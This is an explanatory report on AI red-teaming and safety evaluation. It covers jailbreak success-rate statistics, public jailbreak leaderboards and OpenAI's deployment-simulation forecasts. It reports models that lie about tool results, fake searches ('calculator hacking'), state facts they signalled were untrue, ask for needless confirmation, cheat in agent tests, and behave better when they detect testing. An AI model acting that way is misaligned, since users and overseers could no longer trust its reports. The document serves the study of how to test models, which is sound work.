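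Few people have said what red-teaming includes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned it eight times, but its definition did not specify who should take part, which faults they should be able to catch or what should happen to the results. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) says the term "has taken on a life of its own". Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and found the term applied to work as different as paying people to type hostile questions and secretly corrupting a model's training data. A company that has done either, or much less, can truthfully say it has red-teamed its model.

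Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with outputs whose harmfulness people dispute, such as offensive language or bomb-making instructions already in an encyclopedia, while only 19 concentrated on harms that nearly everyone would condemn, such as leaking private information.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testers focus too much on the model and too little on the people and institutions around it. They want red teams to start before anyone writes code, by asking whether the problem needs AI and who might suffer if the product succeeds. They also call red-teaming "performative" when nobody tracks the faults it finds and verifies the fixes.

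Many harms of ordinary social use would be hard to find by attacking a model. Suppose a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot every night for six months and gradually stops seeing friends. Nobody has tried to trick the chatbot, and perhaps no single reply breaks a rule, so a tester who spends an afternoon looking for forbidden answers would find nothing wrong.

Microsoft's team addresses part of this criticism by imitating innocent users as well as attackers. Its testers have held long conversations in the role of someone who is grieving or thinking about self-harm, and have worked with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the replies. They also asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss, without specifying either person's gender, and checked 50 results per prompt for stereotypes. But a tester playing a grieving person cannot show how months of such conversations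 affect someone who really is grieving. That requires research with real users. NIST (2025) has piloted an assessment that combines model tests, red-teaming and field tests with people.

Defenders can also point to Feffer and colleagues' own finding that, in all six campaigns, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. This is a good reason to keep doing it, but it does not resolve the complaint that companies and governments use the term "red-teaming" to reassure people. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what organisations do with the findings.

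For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China involved in red-teaming at companies, universities and government projects. Their red-teaming usually began after the software was complete, and sometimes just before its public release. By then, a serious fault could mean expensive changes and a delay. One tester said their boss had hinted that the red team should let the defenders win.

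Another interviewee's team tested a weather-forecasting system and was able to interrupt its sensors and invent reports of disasters. Managers at first thought the fake reports might be useful for promoting the product on social media, but later became angry and ordered the team to stop. The defenders had no way to repair the underlying flaw.

Some red teams had no chance to find such problems. One outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive words and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. This kind of test can miss harmful responses that use none of the listed words. An engineer at a shopping company said it aimed to be the second-worst in its industry on AI safety, because regulators would probably pursue the worst company and the safest would give customers a poorer product.

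Few of the teams had studied the people they were supposed to protect. At a company building an AI therapist, psychologists had helped design the product, but the standard psychological questionnaires it gave often confused or annoyed users. In the study's most encouraging example, a user in the same company's tests showed signs of distress, and staff offered to meet the person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up.

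The typical process that Ren and colleagues describe ends with the red team proposing repairs, without a retest. Their study is small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. It cannot show how common these problems are, especially outside China. But it gives concrete examples of what critics had suspected, with managers limiting the search or stopping it once it succeeded. The faults found in those cases were still real, so the criticism that red-teaming is theatre applies to how the organisation handled them.

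### The burden on testers

Red-teamers spend much of their working day trying to produce material that most people would avoid. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on how this affects them and compared them with content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social networks. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that red-teamers, unlike moderators, take on roles and help create the material, which may carry its own risks. For example, a tester may have to write as a child abuser to find out whether a chatbot will help one.

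*AURA* (2024), a study of content workers, including red-teamers, reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and lasting guilt over acts that went against the workers' own values. People who were better at getting a model to produce harmful material could feel worse about themselves. One participant found it easier to use prompts from an existing collection because the ideas were not their own.

Microsoft's team recommends letting testers step away when they need to and providing mental health support, but most of the organisations in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal support. The work tended to go to people with little power to refuse it, such as students, interns and recent graduates. At one company, men who were uncomfortable reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other tasks or left, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

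Automation could reduce some of people's exposure to harmful material, but people first have to label examples to train the tools. One interviewee described the long hours of labelling harmful images for tools that were meant to take over the job.

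## What do attack success rates and clean results prove?

Evaluators often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a scorer (a person or a program) counts as producing the forbidden behaviour. A rate of zero is a clean result, which a developer may report as "no harmful outputs observed". People use success rates to decide which of two chatbots is safer, and clean results to argue that a chatbot is safe enough to release. Either can mislead people who don't know how the testers got it.

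### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions for meaningfully comparing two attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must estimate its quantity accurately. In their medical analogy, a new drug with a 65 per cent survival rate looks better than an old one with 40 per cent, unless the researchers followed patients on the new drug for two years and those on the old one for three.

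In research on jailbreaks, success rates are usually hard to compare because the number of tries differs. Many published attack success rates count the harmful requests that succeeded, not the individual attempts, and a request may count as a success if any one attempt worked. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests against a version of Meta's Llama 2, compared with 31 per cent for an established method. Their method varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. It collected 392 answers to each request, while the established method collected one, and a program picked the most promising of the 392 for scoring.

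That difference matters because a request with a 1 per cent chance of working on any single try has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99^392). The figures of 89 and 31 per cent therefore do not show which method is better.

The number of tries can change which of two systems looks safer. Suppose two chatbots are tested on the same 100 requests. Chatbot A has a 5 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer on each try, whatever the request. Chatbot B always gives a harmful answer to 20 of the requests and never to the other 80. With one try per request, the expected success rate is 5 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B, so A looks safer. With 50 tries per request, A's expected rate rises to 92 per cent, while B's stays at 20 per cent. The one-try comparison is correct for a user who asks once, and the 50-try comparison is correct for an attacker who keeps asking.

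Chouldechova and colleagues found that simply repeating a request can produce much of the success that researchers credit to clever attacks. They took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and gave each one to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak, using a setting that makes the answers unusually varied. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak had reached 88 per cent on that model and many of the others were below 60. The two studies used different scorers, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but researchers who propose a new jailbreak should first show that it succeeds more often than making the plain request 50 times.

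Changing the scorer can also reverse which model looks safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried a jailbreak on two Anthropic models. With a rule-based scorer, the success rate was 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT did the scoring, the rates were 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

Scorers can miss a real success or raise a false alarm. If α is the true success rate, the rate that testers should expect to measure is

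measured rate = (share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

Using the same scorer for every system is not enough to make attack success rates comparable, because the scorer's errors can differ between systems. Suppose half of all attacks really work against each of two chatbots. For one, the scorer catches 90 per cent of the real successes and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the failures, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. For the other, it catches 76 per cent and wrongly flags 16 per cent, so the measured rate is 46 per cent. The chatbots are equally safe and the scorer is 80 per cent accurate on both, yet their measured rates differ by 14 points. In practice, two scorers often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for a harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report a scorer's errors separately for each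 system.

If a test includes harmless requests, a high success rate partly measures the chatbot's willingness to answer ordinary questions. The set of 160 requests included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully, which a chatbot can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues also reviewed the ten requests about political activity and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's rules in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two.

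A chatbot that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of zero but would be useless. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore scores how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones.

### Two public rankings

Two organisations published rankings of safeguards in 2026 that avoid some of these mistakes. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched one of them, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on December 1. Its tests of safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons cover 54 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on each new release and keep the test items private. The score is the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards, so no model looks worse merely because someone attacked it more often.

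In November, the chemical score was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Readers need the number of attempts and the scorer's errors for each model to interpret those gaps, but the tracker's front page shows neither beside the scores. If each model faced 500 attempts, Astra would have 7 breaks and Sol 11 or 12, a difference that chance could easily produce. Gemini would have about 28, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap between it and the other two.

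Gray Swan also publishes results from its open contests, which are harder to compare. In the contest of November 16 to 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke the safeguards 157,308 times. Those breaks amount to 2.8 per cent of messages, but 26 per cent of the participants broke a model at least once. The break rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for the most resistant model to 11.4 per cent for the least resistant. Because Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, someone who succeeds with the tenth message of a conversation has a break rate of one in ten.

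Participants in a contest also adapt their attacks to the answers they get, so no two models face the same attacks, and the 2026 competition on hidden instructions therefore does not give a simple safety ranking. The wide gap it found between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably reflects some real difference, but the difference between success rates of 2 and 3 per cent might only reflect which model the best attackers spent their time on.

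The research nonprofit FAR.AI held more things constant, testing every model with the same attacks, requests, scorer and passing mark. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 attacks from 67 known techniques, combining them at random in 1,000 cases and on an experienced red-teamer's judgement in the other 500. They then looked for universal jailbreaks in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. In each area, an attack had to work on at least half of 8 harmful requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75 per cent of a full set of 72.

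The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The red-teamer's combinations included 385 for Grok, 231 for Gemini and none for the other two.

FAR.AI's test conditions were not quite the same for every model, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes them as "identical". Gemini and Grok ran at their highest reasoning setting throughout, while Claude and GPT ran at a medium setting in the first round. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference cannot explain Claude and GPT's lead. FAR.AI also tested Gemini two weeks before the others and with a much lower limit on answer length, which may have cut off fewer than 0.1 per cent of the answers.

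The scorer is a bigger concern. People labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the automatic scorer had wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless ones and missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks. The miss rate was similar for Gemini (24.7 per cent) and an earlier Grok (23.0 per cent). The team could not estimate it for Claude or GPT, because the 100 answers it checked from an earlier version of each contained no real jailbreaks. The scorer may therefore be worse at recognising harmful answers written by Claude or GPT, but it would have to be much worse to report no universal jailbreaks if there were hundreds.

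The misses probably make Grok and Gemini look better than they are. An attack that really worked on 95 per cent of the requests would score about 73 per cent on average, just below the passing mark.

FAR.AI used its counts to estimate the cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search, at about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These estimates depend on assumptions about how the attacker works. A different calculation put the cost for Grok at $102 to $206 in the four areas where the attacks succeeded, or $719 to $954 if the attacker skipped the cheap first round. The models ranked in the same order in every version that Timm and colleagues tried.

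For Claude and GPT, the cost is "more than $14,200". FAR.AI gave them this figure because it found no successful attack, and it gave Grok the same figure in biology, where the random search also found nothing. The figure mainly reflects how far FAR.AI searched, so it cannot show whether Claude or GPT has the better safeguards. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and its search left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, including automated techniques like the one AISI announced in February.

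### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a proportion p of some type of prompt. The chance that one such prompt produces no harmful answer is 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, these chances multiply, so the chance that n prompts produce no harmful answers is (1 − p)^n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this formula to AI safety tests. It is a single-author preprint, but readers can check its main results on a calculator. Its central example is AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of 520 harmful prompts.

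One can find the highest harm rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result by setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article about treatments with no observed side effects.

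With 520 clean prompts, 3/520 is about 0.58 per cent, and the exact formula gives 0.57 per cent. A tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the harm rate for such prompts is at most 0.57 per cent. This means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than 5 in 100 tests of this size would come out clean.

That finding is informative, but it is still consistent with many harmful answers. If users sent a million prompts of the same type, a rate of 0.57 per cent would mean 5,700 harmful answers. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would give 1,000 and would pass the 520-prompt test 59 per cent of the time.

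| True harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts come out clean | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

The number of prompts needed to rule out a harm grows about tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, enough for harms that occur once in 100 prompts but not for those that occur once in 1,000. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. A company can use them to rule out common faults at modest cost, but no benchmark of practical size can rule out a very rare one. Nobody has good estimates of how rare the most catastrophic failures are, so Kaur does not claim to know which of them are too rare for benchmarks to rule out.

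A clean result is even weaker evidence when the scorer misses harmful answers. If it misses 24 per cent of them, the bound for 520 prompts rises from 0.57 to about 0.75 per cent.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more prompts. Suppose a company says it has cut its model's harm rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement, it would need about 3,700 prompts for each version. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance would be about 23 per cent.

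### How far the result should change someone's mind

A safety team usually has some idea of the risk before testing. The team can work out how much a result should change that opinion by calculating a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the chatbot is unsafe divided by its probability if the chatbot is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

Suppose the team considers a harm rate of 0.1 per cent too high and 0.05 per cent acceptable. The likelihood ratio for 520 clean prompts is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or about 0.77. If the team had thought the two rates equally likely, it should now lower the probability of the higher one from 50 per cent to about 44. If the rates were 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the ratio would be 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate would fall to about 7 per cent.

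Kaur measures this evidence in bits. One bit doubles or halves the odds, and the bits from independent trials add up. The clean result provides 0.38 bits when the team is choosing between the two lower rates and 3.78 bits when it is choosing between the two higher ones. The number of bits a company should require before a release depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

The same reasoning applies to a red-team campaign that fails to break a chatbot. The value of that result depends on how often the same procedure would break unsafe chatbots and how often it would break acceptably safe ones. Suppose a campaign breaks 90 per cent of unsafe chatbots and 10 per cent of safe ones. It fails against 10 per cent of the unsafe ones and 90 per cent of the safe ones, so a failure is nine times as likely if the chatbot is safe. The failure therefore provides log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits of evidence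 that the chatbot is safe. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide as much evidence that a chatbot's harm rate is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

A more aggressive campaign might break 90 per cent of unsafe chatbots and 85 per cent of safe ones. It would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe chatbot as against an unsafe one, so a failure would provide 0.58 bits of evidence that the chatbot is safe. Five such failures in a row would provide 2.92 bits, less than a single failure of the more discriminating campaign. If a campaign broke both kinds equally often, the team would learn nothing from the result.

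Attack success rates alone cannot show this difference, because both campaigns break 90 per cent of unsafe chatbots. AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, so finding another would have done little to distinguish a weak system from a strong one. The time they needed varied widely, so it was more informative.

Kaur made up the percentages in these examples to show how the calculation works. To get real ones, a red team would have to try its procedure on a chatbot with a known fault. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never publish how often their tests catch the fault. Measuring how often the procedure breaks an acceptably safe chatbot is harder, because someone first has to establish that the chatbot is acceptably safe. The estimates will be too optimistic if the model under test, unlike the reference model, detects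 that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

### Prompts that overlap, and prompts nobody would send

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. They might ask for ten phishing emails, each in the name of a different bank. A chatbot that refuses the first will probably refuse the other nine, so the ten prompts provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

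Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are as informative as about 274 independent ones. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, and the equivalent number falls to about 153. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 2 per cent, instead of the 0.57 per cent it gives for 520 independent prompts. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that allows for the groups directly.

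Repeated runs of the same test can also be correlated. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan's test of how often AI agents cheat has 25 scenarios, with each variant repeated five times. The repeats show how consistently an agent behaves in those scenarios but add less information about how it would behave in others. If the correlation between repeats were 0.5, five runs would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

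Readers also need to know what the testers counted. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent of prompts. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response would have been more useful for predicting what users would see, because a user who asks once gets one response.

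The messages in a red-team campaign are even less independent. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the one before, has run one trial, because all 100 may fail for the same reason if the original idea was bad. A second trial would require a fresh start, with a different tester or at least nothing carried over from the first. If all 100 messages failed and a company counted them as separate trials, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the chance that the next message succeeds. The exact formula for one failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95 per cent on the chance that the next campaign succeeds.

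A test with thousands of independent prompts cannot set an upper limit on harm from other kinds of prompt. Suppose a company tests its chatbot only in English, but half its customers write in Spanish. Even if the test finds no harmful answers, the chatbot could give a harmful answer to every Spanish message. To extend the result to Spanish, the company would need a reason to believe that the chatbot behaves similarly in both languages, which the test doesn't provide.

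Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Some difference is expected because most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes, but it means a company cannot use these benchmarks to estimate how often ordinary customers will see a harmful answer. The benchmark prompts might still resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Some developers instead test new models on prompts from past conversations, which produces forecasts they can check after release.

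### What one failure proves

Testers who get a harmful answer and can reproduce it have shown that the system can produce it, but no number of clean results can show that it cannot. Chouldechova and colleagues accept red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof" but criticize the use of success rates for comparisons.

Reproducing the failure is important because the scorer may have been wrong. At the false-alarm rate that FAR.AI measured, a scorer would flag about 230 out of 10,000 harmless answers. A person should read the answer, and the testers should repeat the attack, preferably several times. They may also need an expert to check whether the content would work. FAR.AI's team checked that answers were specific and relevant, but did not directly assess whether they were accurate. A recipe for a weapon that wouldn't work is still a failure of the safeguards, but a much less dangerous one.

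One failure is weak evidence about how common the fault is. Kaur finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This follows from the definitions. Suppose the team is again deciding between harm rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. At the higher rate, it should expect about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so seeing only one points towards the lower rate. A clean result points the same way more strongly (3.78 bits compared with 2.77).

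With rates of 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, a single failure points towards the higher rate and provides 0.63 bits of evidence, compared with 0.38 for a clean result. As the harm becomes rarer, the evidence from a clean result approaches zero and the evidence from a failure approaches one bit. For the rarest harms, a company can learn more from one confirmed failure than from any clean benchmark it could afford to run.

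### What a report has to state

The Frontier Model Forum says valid assessments need consistent procedures across models, suitable controls and baselines, and rigorous analysis. Kaur is more specific about what testers should publish, as are Chouldechova and colleagues.

A company reporting a clean result on phishing should give the details that OpenAI asks for, such as the exact version of the system, as well as its definition of a harmful answer and the exact counts, for example no harmful answers to 520 prompts, with one answer per prompt. If its staff wrote the prompts from 52 templates, it should say so, because the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57 per cent if all the prompts are independent but about 5.6 per cent if the ten prompts from each template always succeed or fail together. It should also publish the scorer's miss rate for this system and explain how the prompts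 differ from what customers and criminals would send.

A company that reports an attack success rate should also report how many tries each request got and whether one success was enough to count the attack as successful. For red-teaming, readers need to know how many separate campaigns were run, how often the same procedure breaks a system with a known fault, and how often it breaks an acceptably safe one. If the rate for the safe system is unknown, an upper limit is enough, because it gives a cautious estimate of how strong the evidence is. Kaur also wants companies to decide before the test what harm rate it must be able to detect, so that they cannot choose a convenient one afterwards.

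A company can do most of this without new experiments, because it already has the counts when it writes the report. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents showed how much using related prompts had affected the results.

For harms too rare for any practical benchmark, Kaur recommends that developers say plainly that clean results cannot establish safety and state what other evidence they rely on.

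## Do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

A company can check whether its tests predict a model's behaviour after release by recording a forecast beforehand and then counting what happens in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for ChatGPT, using a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. The researchers work at OpenAI, and outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same data because the conversations are private.

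### Replaying old conversations

To simulate the release of a new model, a company can take a large random sample of recent conversations with the old model, remove names and account details, cut each conversation off just before one of the old model's replies, and have the new model write that reply instead. For example, if a user asked about a tax form and later asked whether the chatbot had looked up this year's rates, the new model would be given the conversation up to that second question and would answer it.

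An AI grader then checks each new reply for particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as a false claim to have looked up a figure. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000, the company forecasts the same rate after release. After people have used the new model for at least a week, the company runs the same grader on their real conversations and compares the two rates.

Replayed conversations give very different numbers from tests built to be hard. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 produced forbidden harassment content about 18 per cent of the time on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, but an estimated 0.056 per cent of the time on replayed ordinary conversations. Only the second figure estimates what the model would do in ordinary use, before any filters act on its replies.

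The method simulates one reply at a time, so it leaves out how the user would have responded. The researchers tried simulating several turns, but the forecasts did not meaningfully improve. Still, the method cannot measure harm that builds up over months.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of deception or evasion. The forecasts cover only part of what people do with these models, because Williams and colleagues left out business customers, coding tools, users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, and any conversation with an attached file.

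The team reconstructed the forecasts for the earlier models, but for GPT-5.4 it registered its predictions publicly and froze them before any member had looked at the outcomes.

### What the forecasts got right

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which covers nine of the categories. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the old one.

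A company deciding on a release may mainly want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. In 13 cases across three changes of model, one of the nine categories became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent).

Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation still did better, but the gap is smaller and rests on very few cases. The extremism cases also show a weakness of the difficult prompts, since a test that every model passes cannot detect that a problem is growing.

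The simulation also estimated the rates themselves reasonably well. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation is easy to achieve because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

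The table shows three forecasts for GPT-5.4 that did well and three that did badly, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools (inventing or misstating their results) | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
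| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. Lying about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly.

### What they got wrong

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This became three times as common in GPT-5.4, although the simulation had predicted that it would almost disappear. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

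Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. If the grader flagged K of N real replies and the forecast rate was p, the score was

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 categories and worse in 9, but its average score was slightly worse. The statistical test gave a p-value of 0.66. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three.

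That average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation would have been ahead if the category for stating untrue facts were excluded, and much further behind without its success on lying about tools. The result is too sensitive to single categories to show that the simulation is useless, but it gives a company no reason to prefer the simulation for all behaviours.

OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories that changed most, where the simulation gave a closer estimate than a forecast of no change in 8. It did so in only 3 of the other 9. A forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed, although it makes sense to care most about large changes. Before the release, nobody knows which categories will change most, so a safety team that sees a forecast of a sharp fall in calculator hacking cannot tell whether the forecast will succeed, as it did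 for lying about tools, or fail.

The simulation did better in the comparison with difficult prompts, where its estimates scored higher in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the difficult-prompt forecasts were a weak baseline, because the researchers converted the prompt results into real rates by fitting a line for each category to results from only three earlier models.

The team has not yet shown that a forecast completed before a release can clearly beat the simple alternatives. Its first predictions, registered on March 6 before GPT-5.4 came out, did not significantly beat either one (p = 0.13 against difficult prompts and 0.64 against no change). After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20. These clearly beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.006). The team then found two errors in the figures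 it had been comparing against, both of which had made the simulation look better, and corrected them to produce the final results. The team, which is unusually open about all this, says that the p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the real product works. To separate these causes, the researchers also took users' conversations with GPT-5.4 and replayed them with the same model. The questions then matched those from real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation.

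Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation didn't fully reproduce the product. If it had, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. That is encouraging, because it is easier to fix software than to foresee what people will ask, but only later forecasts can show whether the fix worked. When OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it called the method "still experimental" and said the estimates sometimes had significant biases.

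Misbehaviour rates also change while a model is in use. For the typical category, they varied more during that period than between one model and the next. OpenAI changes ChatGPT's standing instructions after a release, which may explain some of the variation. A forecast that is accurate for a model's first three weeks could therefore be wrong two months later. The researchers think replaying only the most recent conversations might help.

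Comparing the forecast with the later count cannot reveal errors that affect both. The same grader produces both, so if it misses a subtle form of deception in the simulation, it will probably miss it in real use too, and the forecast will look accurate. For some categories, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may be harder to read in future models. The study counted bad replies but did not track what happened to the people who received them.

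### Models that act

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session to read files, run programs and make changes. The company cannot recreate all of these steps exactly, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another AI model make up the tools' responses. This simulator has access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Williams and colleagues developed it using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They showed a judging model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had no extra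 information, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all four kinds, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

Simulations that look realistic may still predict incorrectly. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on that model's own sessions, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which is a good sign. For GPT-5.5, the study reports the forecasts but not the actual rates that followed.

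OpenAI has kept using the method. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to its alignment section that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

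### A version for outsiders

Independent evaluators have no access to ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

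That is better than one might expect from such old data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. In six categories of misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest.

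Public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of those models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two tests ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. The WildChat test may measure something that also matters in dangerous situations, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults. They also concede that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Agreement between the two tests does not show that either predicts what users will experience with products from companies other than OpenAI. To find out, those companies would have to compare the results with their own private data, as OpenAI did.

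### Events that are too rare to replay

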